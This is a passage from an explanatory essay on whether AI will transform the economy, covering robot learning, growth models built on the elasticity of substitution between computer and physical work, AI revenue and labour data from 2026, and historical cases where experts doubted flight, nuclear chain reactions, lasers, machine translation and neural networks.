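Developers added language models to these systems late, in a supporting role. In 2024, Waymo's researchers built an experimental driver called EMMA from Gemini. It took camera images and wrote the car's next positions as text, but it could handle only a few frames at a time, couldn't use the laser scanners and needed a lot of computing. The design Waymo described for its cars in December 2025 is more cautious. A fast network combines the sensor data, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets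 rare scenes that call for general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both pass their results to a network that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. Waymo also simulates rare events, such as tornadoes, with a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3.

Driving is easier than housework in some ways. A car has few controls and mainly has to avoid touching anything, while the hands on Apollo 2 have 22 movable joints and have to touch things to be useful. Companies can also collect driving data from cars that people are already driving. Waymo cars can request advice from remote staff in unclear situations, but when a power cut put out many traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that some stood blocking the streets.

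### Can a robot learn as a child does?

LeCun has long pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. No robot learns a household task with so little practice. In October 2025, he said none of the companies making humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be generally useful.

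Martin Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied robots for more than four decades. He thinks some of the advances behind chatbots can help to build a robot's brain, but he told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, for *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), that picking up a mug is "much more complex than just predicting the next word". Someone whose knee hurts in the morning adjusts their walk slightly without having to think about it, and Hebert attributes this to a general model of movement in the nervous system.

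A common reply to LeCun is that a ten-year-old has already had years of practice handling objects. The fair comparison is therefore with how fast a robot learns after pretraining. By that standard, adapting to a new body from 200 examples is real progress, but it is still far from the ability of a child, who doesn't need 200 demonstrations to load an unfamiliar dishwasher.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots don't have to learn like children to become useful. Engineers can combine learned skills with conventional methods until a robot is good enough to sell, then improve it with the data it collects at work. Goldberg's main example is Waymo, whose cars took far more than 20 hours to learn to drive but now carry paying passengers. The approach is unproven for housework, because a home robot has to handle many more kinds of object,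 and no company has yet made one reliable enough to sell and improve this way on a large scale.

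## Would automating only computer work transform the economy?

If language models learned to do everything a person can do at a computer, but robots stayed about as capable as they are now, banks and software companies would need few staff. People would still have to build houses, cook meals and nurse patients. Output might only double, or it might grow fifty-fold, depending on how much of today's work is done at a computer and whether more of that work can make up for a shortage of other work.

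### How much work can people do remotely?

Economists often use the jobs people can do from home as a stand-in for computer work. In 2020, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used survey data on nearly 1,000 American occupations to identify these jobs. They ruled out occupations in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day or rarely use email. The remaining jobs made up 37% of American jobs and 46% of all wages.

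Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, counted tasks instead of whole jobs. In 2025, for Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett had GPT-4o label every task in the same database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. But all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. An AI without a body could therefore take over part of a great many jobs but the whole of rather few. (Barnett checked only a small sample of the labels by hand.)

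*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, 2023) reports that Americans spent 28% of their paid workdays at home in June 2023, four times the share in 2019. This share is lower than Dingel and Neiman's figure partly because many people who could work from home still go to an office.

In the United States, remote work accounts for slightly less than half of wages, the threshold in Karnofsky's test, and far less than half of jobs. The worldwide share is probably lower, because a larger share of people elsewhere work on farms. So even language models that automated all remote work would have to qualify as transformative in another way, such as by making the economy grow enormously.

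### The arithmetic of automating half the work

Let A be the amount of computer work in an economy and B the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, and each has a weight of one half. A standard formula for total output, Y, is

Y = (0.5·A^r + 0.5·B^r)^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with the other. If computer work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, the economy uses about s% more of it relative to physical work.

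Take s = 0.5. Then r is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Ten times as much computer work raises output to 1.8 times its original level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98 times. Even unlimited computer work only doubles output, because an architect who can produce a thousand plans a day doesn't get a house built any sooner if there aren't enough bricklayers. If everyone who used to work at a computer moves to physical work and does it as well as existing physical workers, the amount of physical work doubles and the limit rises to four times the original output.

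When s is above 1, there is no limit. The table shows the effect of s, with equally good AI in every row.

| s | Output with 100 times the computer work | Limit with unlimited computer work | Limit if physical work also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | none | none |
| 2 | 30 | none | none |

Two people can therefore agree about what language models will be able to do and still disagree about whether the economy will double or grow thirtyfold. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to this kind of bottleneck.

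### What economists know about s

Barnett thinks s is well above 1. The main evidence is that about a third of American workers switched to working from home during the pandemic, yet GDP fell by only about 9%. Fitting the formula to American data from 2008 onwards gave s = 12.9, which Barnett said to take with "a huge grain of salt". Barnett also looked at how easily employers substitute skilled workers for unskilled ones, for which a review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, with a true value perhaps nearer 4. As a pessimistic case, Barnett used 0.5, a value economists sometimes assume for food and other goods.

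Barnett then assumed that AI multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced workers moved to other tasks. American GDP would roughly double with s = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with s = 10. Barnett considered the larger increase more likely. Over a decade, these increases would mean annual growth of about 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high s. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and that government spending supported the economy. Most people who worked remotely were also doing the same jobs as before in a different place, so their experience doesn't show that extra accounting, for example, can replace plumbing.

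Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think s is well below 1. They call the tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they set s at 0.3 for their main calculations, partly because studies of how easily machines replace labour almost always find values below 1. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This fits a value of s below 1, because a very abundant input then becomes so cheap that the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it.

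They also give an example in which cognitive work earns a third of GDP, or half of all labour income. If machines could do an unlimited amount of that work and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with s = 0.3, rise by half with s = 0.5, and more than triple with s = 0.75.

None of these estimates directly compares computer work with physical work. Skilled workers include surgeons, who do physical work, and the studies of machines and labour cover every kind of machine. The evidence on computers comes closest, but ordinary software needs people to operate it, and a capable agent could replace those people.

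Even a perfect measurement of s today might not answer the question, because s can change as computer work becomes more plentiful. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* illustrates this with an economy of accountants and bricklayers, who all need some computer work and some physical work. At first, customers respond to cheap computer work by buying more accounting and less bricklaying, so s is about 10. But once computer work is abundant, accounting firms' need for physical work limits what they can produce. In one version, output stalls at 2.3 times its starting level. In another, it reaches 50 times that level because nearly all resources move into accounting. The numbers are invented, but both versions start with almost the same s, so data from small changes can't be used to distinguish them. For an increase in computer work as large as a hundredfold, it seems safer to assume that s is below 1.

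### Could cheap research loosen the limit?

So far B has changed only when people moved into physical work. But if language models make research cheap, they could help invent better robots, materials and building methods, which would make physical work more productive. They could also guide a novice electrician through a repair over an earpiece. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the strongest version of the research argument, in which a superintelligence works out how to build robots that perform as well as people. If machines can do every task, many growth models predict annual growth of 20% or more.

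With s = 0.5 and unlimited computer work, the formula reduces to output = 2 × B, so after the initial doubling the economy grows only as fast as physical work improves. To raise output to ten times today's level, this research would have to make physical work five times as productive, which would take 17 years at 10% a year.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback, in which automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve machines, and the machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their present trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The model then breaks down before 2060, when income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people. With s = 0.3, if people always have to do 5% of tasks,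 such as looking after a confused patient at night, unlimited automation of the rest multiplies output by only about 3.6.

For these simulations, Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's rough estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also base their fast case on the computer industry's past, and AI could be faster. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

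Physical automation could also lag by a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap is long because the paper assumes that physical tasks need vastly more computing power. The example is a reason to take a long delay seriously, but it is not a forecast, because robot developers are also short of data and better methods could reduce the computing they need.

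### Experiments, factories and permits

Barnett and Ege Erdil, another former Epoch AI researcher, doubt that research will be the main route to rapid growth. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that spending on research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, and some from better management and learning on the job. They expect AI to add more by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by doing research.

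They also argue that research needs more than thinking. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do needed reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. Some of their other examples, such as planning a study, look more feasible for agents in late 2026 than they did in 2025. But preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely still require physical work in a laboratory.

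The historical share may underestimate how much automated research could add to growth. Research contributed a fifth of growth when researchers were scarce and expensive, and no economy has had a thousand times as many. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that only automated research, but did so fully, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a 2025 discussion between them, gives Barnett's median date for American growth exceeding 5% as 2035–2040 and Erdil's as 2055–2060. They differ partly because Erdil thinks routine and physical tasks are harder for AI than mathematics or coding.

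Even with a good robot design, factories would still have to build the robots. If they made a million in the first year and doubled production every year, they would take ten years to make about a billion. Until there were enough robots to do the work, people would have to build many of the factories and mine much of the metal. Automating computer work also requires physical goods. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) counts both robots and AI's own computers as physical capital, which the economy has to produce before AI can use it.

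Regulation would slow some fields more than others. A language model might design a drug in an afternoon, but testing it could still require a trial that follows patients for five years. Governments could approve robots for warehouses long before allowing them to rewire homes or care for children. These delays are partly a political choice, since governments could speed up approvals if the benefits were obvious.

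### What has happened so far

AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's figure had nearly tripled in a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's had risen about twelvefold, but that its growth was slowing and it had returned to an operating loss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) described OpenAI's sales as flat through October and November.

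The two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year, or roughly a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Jobs that Americans can do from home pay roughly $9 trillion a year, so the companies' revenue equals about 1% of that pay. Revenue understates how much work AI does, because an agent can cost far less than an employee. Even so, revenue would probably be much larger if AI had already taken over most computer work.

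Some employers say AI has let them cut jobs. In early 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). But a company may have other reasons for layoffs, and one company can't represent all the jobs AI might affect. In January, Stevens (2026) noted in *Payrolls to Prompts* that there was still little evidence on how businesses' spending on AI affected their hiring.

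American businesses outside farming used 0.2% more hours of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is evidence against mass displacement so far, but the total could hide a shift from jobs exposed to AI to other jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that richer households spend more on services such as health care, which can create jobs while automation removes others. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that most human work would survive artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, high employment wouldn't prove that AI had failed to transform the economy.

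Productivity growth looks stronger, but AI may not be the reason. Output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter, the fastest since 2020, but the Bureau first estimated 3.6%, so single-quarter figures are unreliable. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. The Bureau doesn't say how much of this growth since 2019 comes from AI, and the period began three years before ChatGPT's release. In manufacturing, where physical work matters most, productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

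At 2.4% annual growth, output per hour doubles in 29 years. In Barnett's pessimistic scenario, GDP doubles in ten years. The Industrial Revolution eventually made people in the richest countries more than ten times as productive, so a single doubling would be closer to the effect of electricity, which falls below Karnofsky's threshold. Growth alone would probably reach that threshold only with a high s or large improvements in physical work, and the 2026 figures show no clear sign of either.

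AI's share of income may eventually show which side is right about s. It will rise at first whatever s is, because companies are only starting to use the technology, just as computers' share rose in the late 1990s. If the share is still rising once AI is cheap and does most office work, s is probably above 1. A falling share at that point would suggest that physical work had become the main limit on output.

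## Technologies that experts thought implausible before they worked

People who expect language models to transform the world often remind doubters that experts once dismissed aeroplanes and atomic energy too. Some of the quotations they use are false. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly declared that everything that could be invented had been, but nobody has found the remark in anything he said or wrote. Other quotations are genuine but leave out the experts' reasoning, which shows what they thought was missing and where they went wrong.

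### Powered flight

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, one of America's best-known astronomers, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that an aeroplane able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be built by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

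The geometry is right, but lift also depends on speed. Engineers of the time calculated it as

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the wing area, V is the speed through the air, C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. A machine twice the size can support eight times the weight by flying about 1.41 times as fast, because 1.41² is 2. That takes roughly 1.41 times as much engine power per pound of weight, and engines were improving much faster than that. Introducing a talk by Wilbur Wright, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), the same month, the engineer Octave Chanute said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in 15 years.

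Newcomb was less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. In October 1903 he compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, but he added that past experience did not make the impossibility of flight "a necessary conclusion", according to Today in Science History. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in the 1890s that he had "not a molecule of faith" in flight, according to the University of Houston. He is also often credited with the blunter claim that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but usually without a source.

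Even the Wright brothers doubted that people would fly soon. Accepting a medal in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", according to the collection *Great Aviation Quotes*. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so the two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. These are all recollections, so Wilbur's exact words are uncertain.

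Wilbur was discouraged because the brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA. Yet within weeks of leaving their camp, he gave the talk that Chanute introduced. He said people already knew, up to a point, how to build wings that would carry a man and engines that would drive them, but could not yet balance and steer a machine in the air. Once they could, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He had correctly identified the biggest gap but still overestimated the wait by 48 years.

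### How the Wrights solved it

Wilbur Wright thought people had failed to learn to control aircraft because they had hardly practised. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 flights before a fall killed him in 1896, but Wilbur calculated that they added up to only five hours in the air over five years. Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, so that one side met the wind at a steeper angle and gained lift. In 1901 they found that this could turn the glider the wrong way, because the steeper wing also met more resistance and slowed down. They solved this by adding a movable rudder that worked with the twisting.

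They also measured wings themselves. Over the winter of 1901–02 they tried more than 200 shapes in a small wind tunnel and studied about 45 closely. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that they were surprised to find Lilienthal's measurements correct. One real error was in k, for which engineers had long used 0.005. The true value is about 0.0033, so the standard formula overstated lift by about half. The brothers had also mistakenly applied Lilienthal's values of C to wings of a different shape. In a 1908 article in *The Century*, they wrote that they had thrown out the existing data altogether, which makes the earlier science sound worse than it was.

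In 1902 the Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides with their new wings and rudder. They then designed their own propellers, treating each blade as a wing travelling in a spiral. The propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed, so the aeroplane could fly with a smaller engine.

### Was the engine or the control system central?

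Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a $50,000 government grant and a much better engine than the Wrights. Two of his steam-powered models had each flown more than half a mile in 1896, and he believed he could simply build a larger one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* describes how his assistant Charles Manly and the engineer Stephen Balzer spent five years on a 120-pound engine that produced 52 horsepower. The Wrights' mechanic built their engine in about six weeks, and it weighed roughly 15 pounds per horsepower, no better than the petrol engines Chanute had described in 1901.

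| | Langley's machine | The Wrights' machine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 52 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Wings | enlarged from successful models | designed from the brothers' own measurements |
| Control | very limited | twisting wings, a rudder and a front elevator |
| Pilot's flying experience | none | years of gliding |
| Result in late 1903 | two crashes at launch | four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds |

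Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* says the controls on Langley's machine were so primitive that Manly would have been little more than a passenger. The crashes don't prove that poor control was to blame, because both happened at launch, before Manly could steer, and in the second the wings broke. Better evidence of poor control came in 1914, when the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss and others modified the machine and got it into the air. Even with an 80-horsepower engine, none of the pilots could turn it more than a few degrees.

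Powered flight needed both an engine and control. In 1886, when the lightest engine weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, the engine was the obvious obstacle. By 1903 a small workshop could build a good enough engine, so the Wrights' advantages were control, wing data and practice. Langley had kept improving a part that was no longer the main obstacle. Similarly, we can't tell from a language model's power alone whether a more powerful one is what AI needs next or whether it resembles Langley's engine.

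The Wright brothers' flights of December 1903 convinced few people, since only five outsiders saw them. When about a dozen reporters came to watch in May 1904, the engine misfired and the machine failed to take off. The brothers did not fully solve the problem of balance in turns until September 1905. *Scientific American* did not write that there could be "no further doubt" until after flights in May 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. That year thousands of people watched Wilbur fly in France. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* recounts that Orville said scarcely anyone had believed in flight before seeing it.

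### Nuclear energy

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day, *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". The journal *Nature*, in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such hopes "the merest moonshine".

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that the remark was reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at light elements. A proton with an energy of half a million electronvolts could split a lithium nucleus and release about 17 million, some 35 times what the proton had brought. But nearly all the protons missed or bounced off. If one in 100 million split a nucleus, a rough figure for the early experiments, then

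energy out ÷ energy in = 35 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.00000035

Better aim was unlikely to close a gap that large. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in Backreaction, thinks Rutherford was also trying to postpone a terrible new weapon that he privately foresaw. That is possible, but Rutherford had a sound reason for what he said.

He mistakenly drew a conclusion about all nuclear reactions from an argument about one method. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. The same report in *Nature* predicted that the neutron would become a very powerful research tool.

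The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and was annoyed by it. While crossing a street, he realised that if a neutron could split a nucleus that then released two more neutrons, the process could feed itself. BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story in two ways. In one the idea came to him the same day, and in the other it took him until October. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, then a single neutron grows after n rounds to

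neutrons = k^n

If each neutron leads to two in the next round (k = 2), 80 rounds give about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Szilard's idea removed Rutherford's objection, because the reaction would supply its own neutrons instead of needing an accelerator to produce each one. But he didn't know which element would work, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. By December 1938 he had nearly given up, just as chemists in Berlin were finding that neutrons split uranium.

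Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, about the chance of a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange from Szilard's recollections. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant there was only a remote possibility, which he then put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when people may die of it.

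Ten per cent was a defensible estimate, since nobody yet knew how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Within months, teams in Paris and New York found that it releases more than two on average. That made a chain reaction possible but not certain, because uranium and the materials around it also absorb neutrons. Despite his estimate, Fermi led the team that achieved one. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, they started a reactor made of uranium and carefully purified graphite, with k at about 1.0006.

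The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. That leaves out his failed searches and the many smaller piles that Fermi's team built first to measure k. Those measurements had removed most of the doubt before the team started the reactor.

### The laser

Researchers in 1960 broadly agreed that a laser was possible but disagreed about what to make it from. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow had published the theory in 1958, and several laboratories were racing to build a laser. Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, built the first one using ruby, a material Schawlow had judged unsuitable.

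When light passes an excited atom, it can make the atom give out more light of exactly the same kind. An atom in the lower energy state absorbs the light instead. So a material amplifies light only if

atoms in the upper state > atoms in the lower state

The chromium atoms that give ruby its colour normally rest in the lower state, so Maiman had to excite more than half of them, which takes a great deal of power. In most of the gases his rivals preferred, the lower state is nearly empty, so exciting a few atoms is enough. A published measurement had also suggested that ruby gave back as red light only about 1% of the energy it absorbed.

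Maiman measured this again and found that ruby re-emitted most of the energy it absorbed. He also realized that a laser didn't have to shine continuously, so he could use a photographic flash lamp, which gets too hot to run for long but is bright enough to excite the atoms for about a thousandth of a second. He put a small ruby rod inside a coiled flash lamp and had a working laser in May 1960.

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that few of the researchers in the race expected the winning design to be viable. He adds that Maiman's rivals were pursuing designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. They doubted ruby partly because of one wrong number, which any of them could have checked, and they had set themselves a harder goal than they needed to.

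### Penicillin and the Atlantic telegraph

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 but insisted it was suitable only for treating surface infections. He had some reason for doubt, because penicillin was unstable and hard to purify. About ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began work at Oxford on penicillin as an injected drug. Korzekwa blames the delay largely on scepticism and confusion about penicillin's chemistry and medical value. The first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, began to recover in 1941 but died when the supply ran out. His improvement was good evidence that the drug worked inside the body, and the remaining problem was making enough of it.

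The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, had the opposite problem, since its builders were confident but disagreed about how it worked. William Thomson had calculated that a long cable smears out each pulse, by an amount that grows with the square of its length:

delay ∝ length²

Doubling a cable's length would therefore quadruple the time each pulse needed. Thomson wanted weak currents and a very sensitive receiver. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected the calculation and tried to force signals through with about 2,000 volts. The cable took a whole day to carry a message the length of a couple of tweets, and it failed after three weeks. A lasting cable followed in 1866, using Thomson's instruments. Thomson, who had been right about the telegraph, later became Lord Kelvin, the same man who had no faith in flight.

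### Machines that translate

Experts at first expected too much of computers in language. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organisers had chosen the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, said that in "five, perhaps three years" machine translation might well be a reality "in important functional areas of several languages". His forecast was slightly more cautious than the promise often attributed to the organisers, that they would solve machine translation within three to five years, but it was still far too optimistic.

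The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, explained in 1960 why he had lost hope. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a boy's lost toy box. A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Grammar and a dictionary can't settle this, so a machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia, an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical".

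In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding disappeared. Narrow systems survived. From 1977 a Canadian program called METEO translated close to 80,000 words of weather forecasts a day from English into French, which was possible because forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence.

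In the late 1980s, IBM researchers had a computer estimate from millions of translated sentences which words and phrases usually correspond, instead of writing translation rules. The researchers later recounted that one referee rejected the approach with the comment, "The crude force of computers is not science." Google launched a translation service built on statistics in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. By 2024, a general language model ranked among the best systems in the annual machine translation contest.

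Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that people would have to write all that knowledge down for the machine. A language model learns the relative sizes of boxes, pens and playpens because this helps it predict text, and today's models handle his sentence easily. He hadn't considered this way of learning, which overcame his objection much as the neutron overcame Rutherford's.

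### Neural networks

The networks behind this success had also been met with excitement and then dismissal. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, and *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert responded in 1969 with a mathematical book, *Perceptrons*.

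A simple case shows the kind of limit they studied. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and switches on if the total is above a threshold c. It then has to satisfy four conditions:

a > c, b > c, 0 ≤ c, a + b ≤ c

The first two conditions give a + b > 2c. Since c is not negative, 2c is at least c, so a + b > c, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

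A network with a middle layer doesn't have this difficulty, because one of its units can detect when both inputs are 1 and cancel the output. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending their study to such networks would be "sterile". Their proofs covered only the simple network, but many readers just remembered that neural networks had failed.

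Early neural networks lacked, among other things, a good way to train their middle layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Many researchers still had doubts, and through the 1990s and 2000s they preferred other methods that were easier to analyse and often did better on the small datasets then available. The turning point came in 2012, when a network trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. It still used backpropagation, and the biggest changes since 1986 were more data and much faster chips, along with some better training techniques.

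Translation then helped to produce today's language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Other researchers soon trained the same kind of network to predict text in general. Neural networks, which experts had twice given up on, became the basis of systems that now prove theorems. However, the networks and computers of 1969 could not have done this, so the sceptics were right about what worked at the time.

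### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa proposed four patterns in cases like these. The first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use. The technology then improves very quickly. Lesser-known but notable advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Right up to the breakthrough, experts disagree about which methods will work.

Korzekwa presents these four claims as impressions rather than tested findings, and puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. If the claims were independent and equally reliable, that would mean about 84% confidence in each, since 0.84^4 is about 0.5. The technologies came from a list of suspected sudden jumps, so they may not be representative of technologies in general.

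The first pattern fits most of the cases well. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first atomic bomb, which its builders needed to work as a weapon straight away. But the first reactor came earlier and produced only about half a watt, so nuclear energy is an exception only if the bomb, rather than the reactor, counts as the first version.

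Lasers and nuclear reactors both fit the second pattern. Before 1945, the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser was invented, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, which is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention. Reactor power also rose quickly, from half a watt in 1942 to 250 million watts by early 1945. Korzekwa gives computer hardware as a counterexample, because it improved at a very steady pace through several changes of technology.

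Machine translation is another counterexample. The 1954 Georgetown demonstration was poor, as the pattern requires, but decades of slow progress followed. The pattern might fit if we counted from neural translation in the 2010s instead, but choosing that starting point requires knowing in advance which demonstration would lead to faster progress, which an observer in 1954 could not have known.

The third pattern is looser, as Korzekwa admits. Lighter engines and better gliders came before the aeroplane, and brighter lamps came before the laser. But technological progress in general was accelerating between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention of that period would have followed a burst of progress. The public could also become more sceptical despite such progress. The Wrights recalled in The Century that by 1900, after several deaths and expensive failures, people ranked believers in flight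 with the inventors of perpetual motion.

The fourth pattern, disagreement among experts, appears in every case here. But Korzekwa adds that the experts usually agreed on the outline of the problem and "mostly knew what they didn't know". For example, researchers argued about whether penicillin was stable enough to be a drug, but they didn't doubt that the mould produced something that killed bacteria. Wilbur Wright could list the parts of a flying machine and say which one was missing.

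Korzekwa thought AI was unlikely to follow these patterns. If it did, experts would keep arguing about which methods could work until someone demonstrated the capability. Four years later, they are still arguing about language models, and their disagreement is more fundamental than the one about penicillin. Hassabis, LeCun and Amodei disagree about whether anything important is missing and, if so, what it is.

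## What the historical cases can and cannot show

By themselves, the doubts about aeroplanes and nuclear reactors are a poor guide to language models, because both inventions succeeded. A fair test would also include inventions that experts rightly doubted and ones they promised that never arrived.

### Yudkowsky's argument about doubt

The most careful argument of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), predates today's language models. Yudkowsky argued that people will get no clear signal that AGI is close. He compared them to students in a 1968 experiment who were filling in forms when smoke drifted into the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, while students who were alone reacted 75% of the time because they had nobody to look foolish in front of. A fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky thought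 AGI would have no equivalent.

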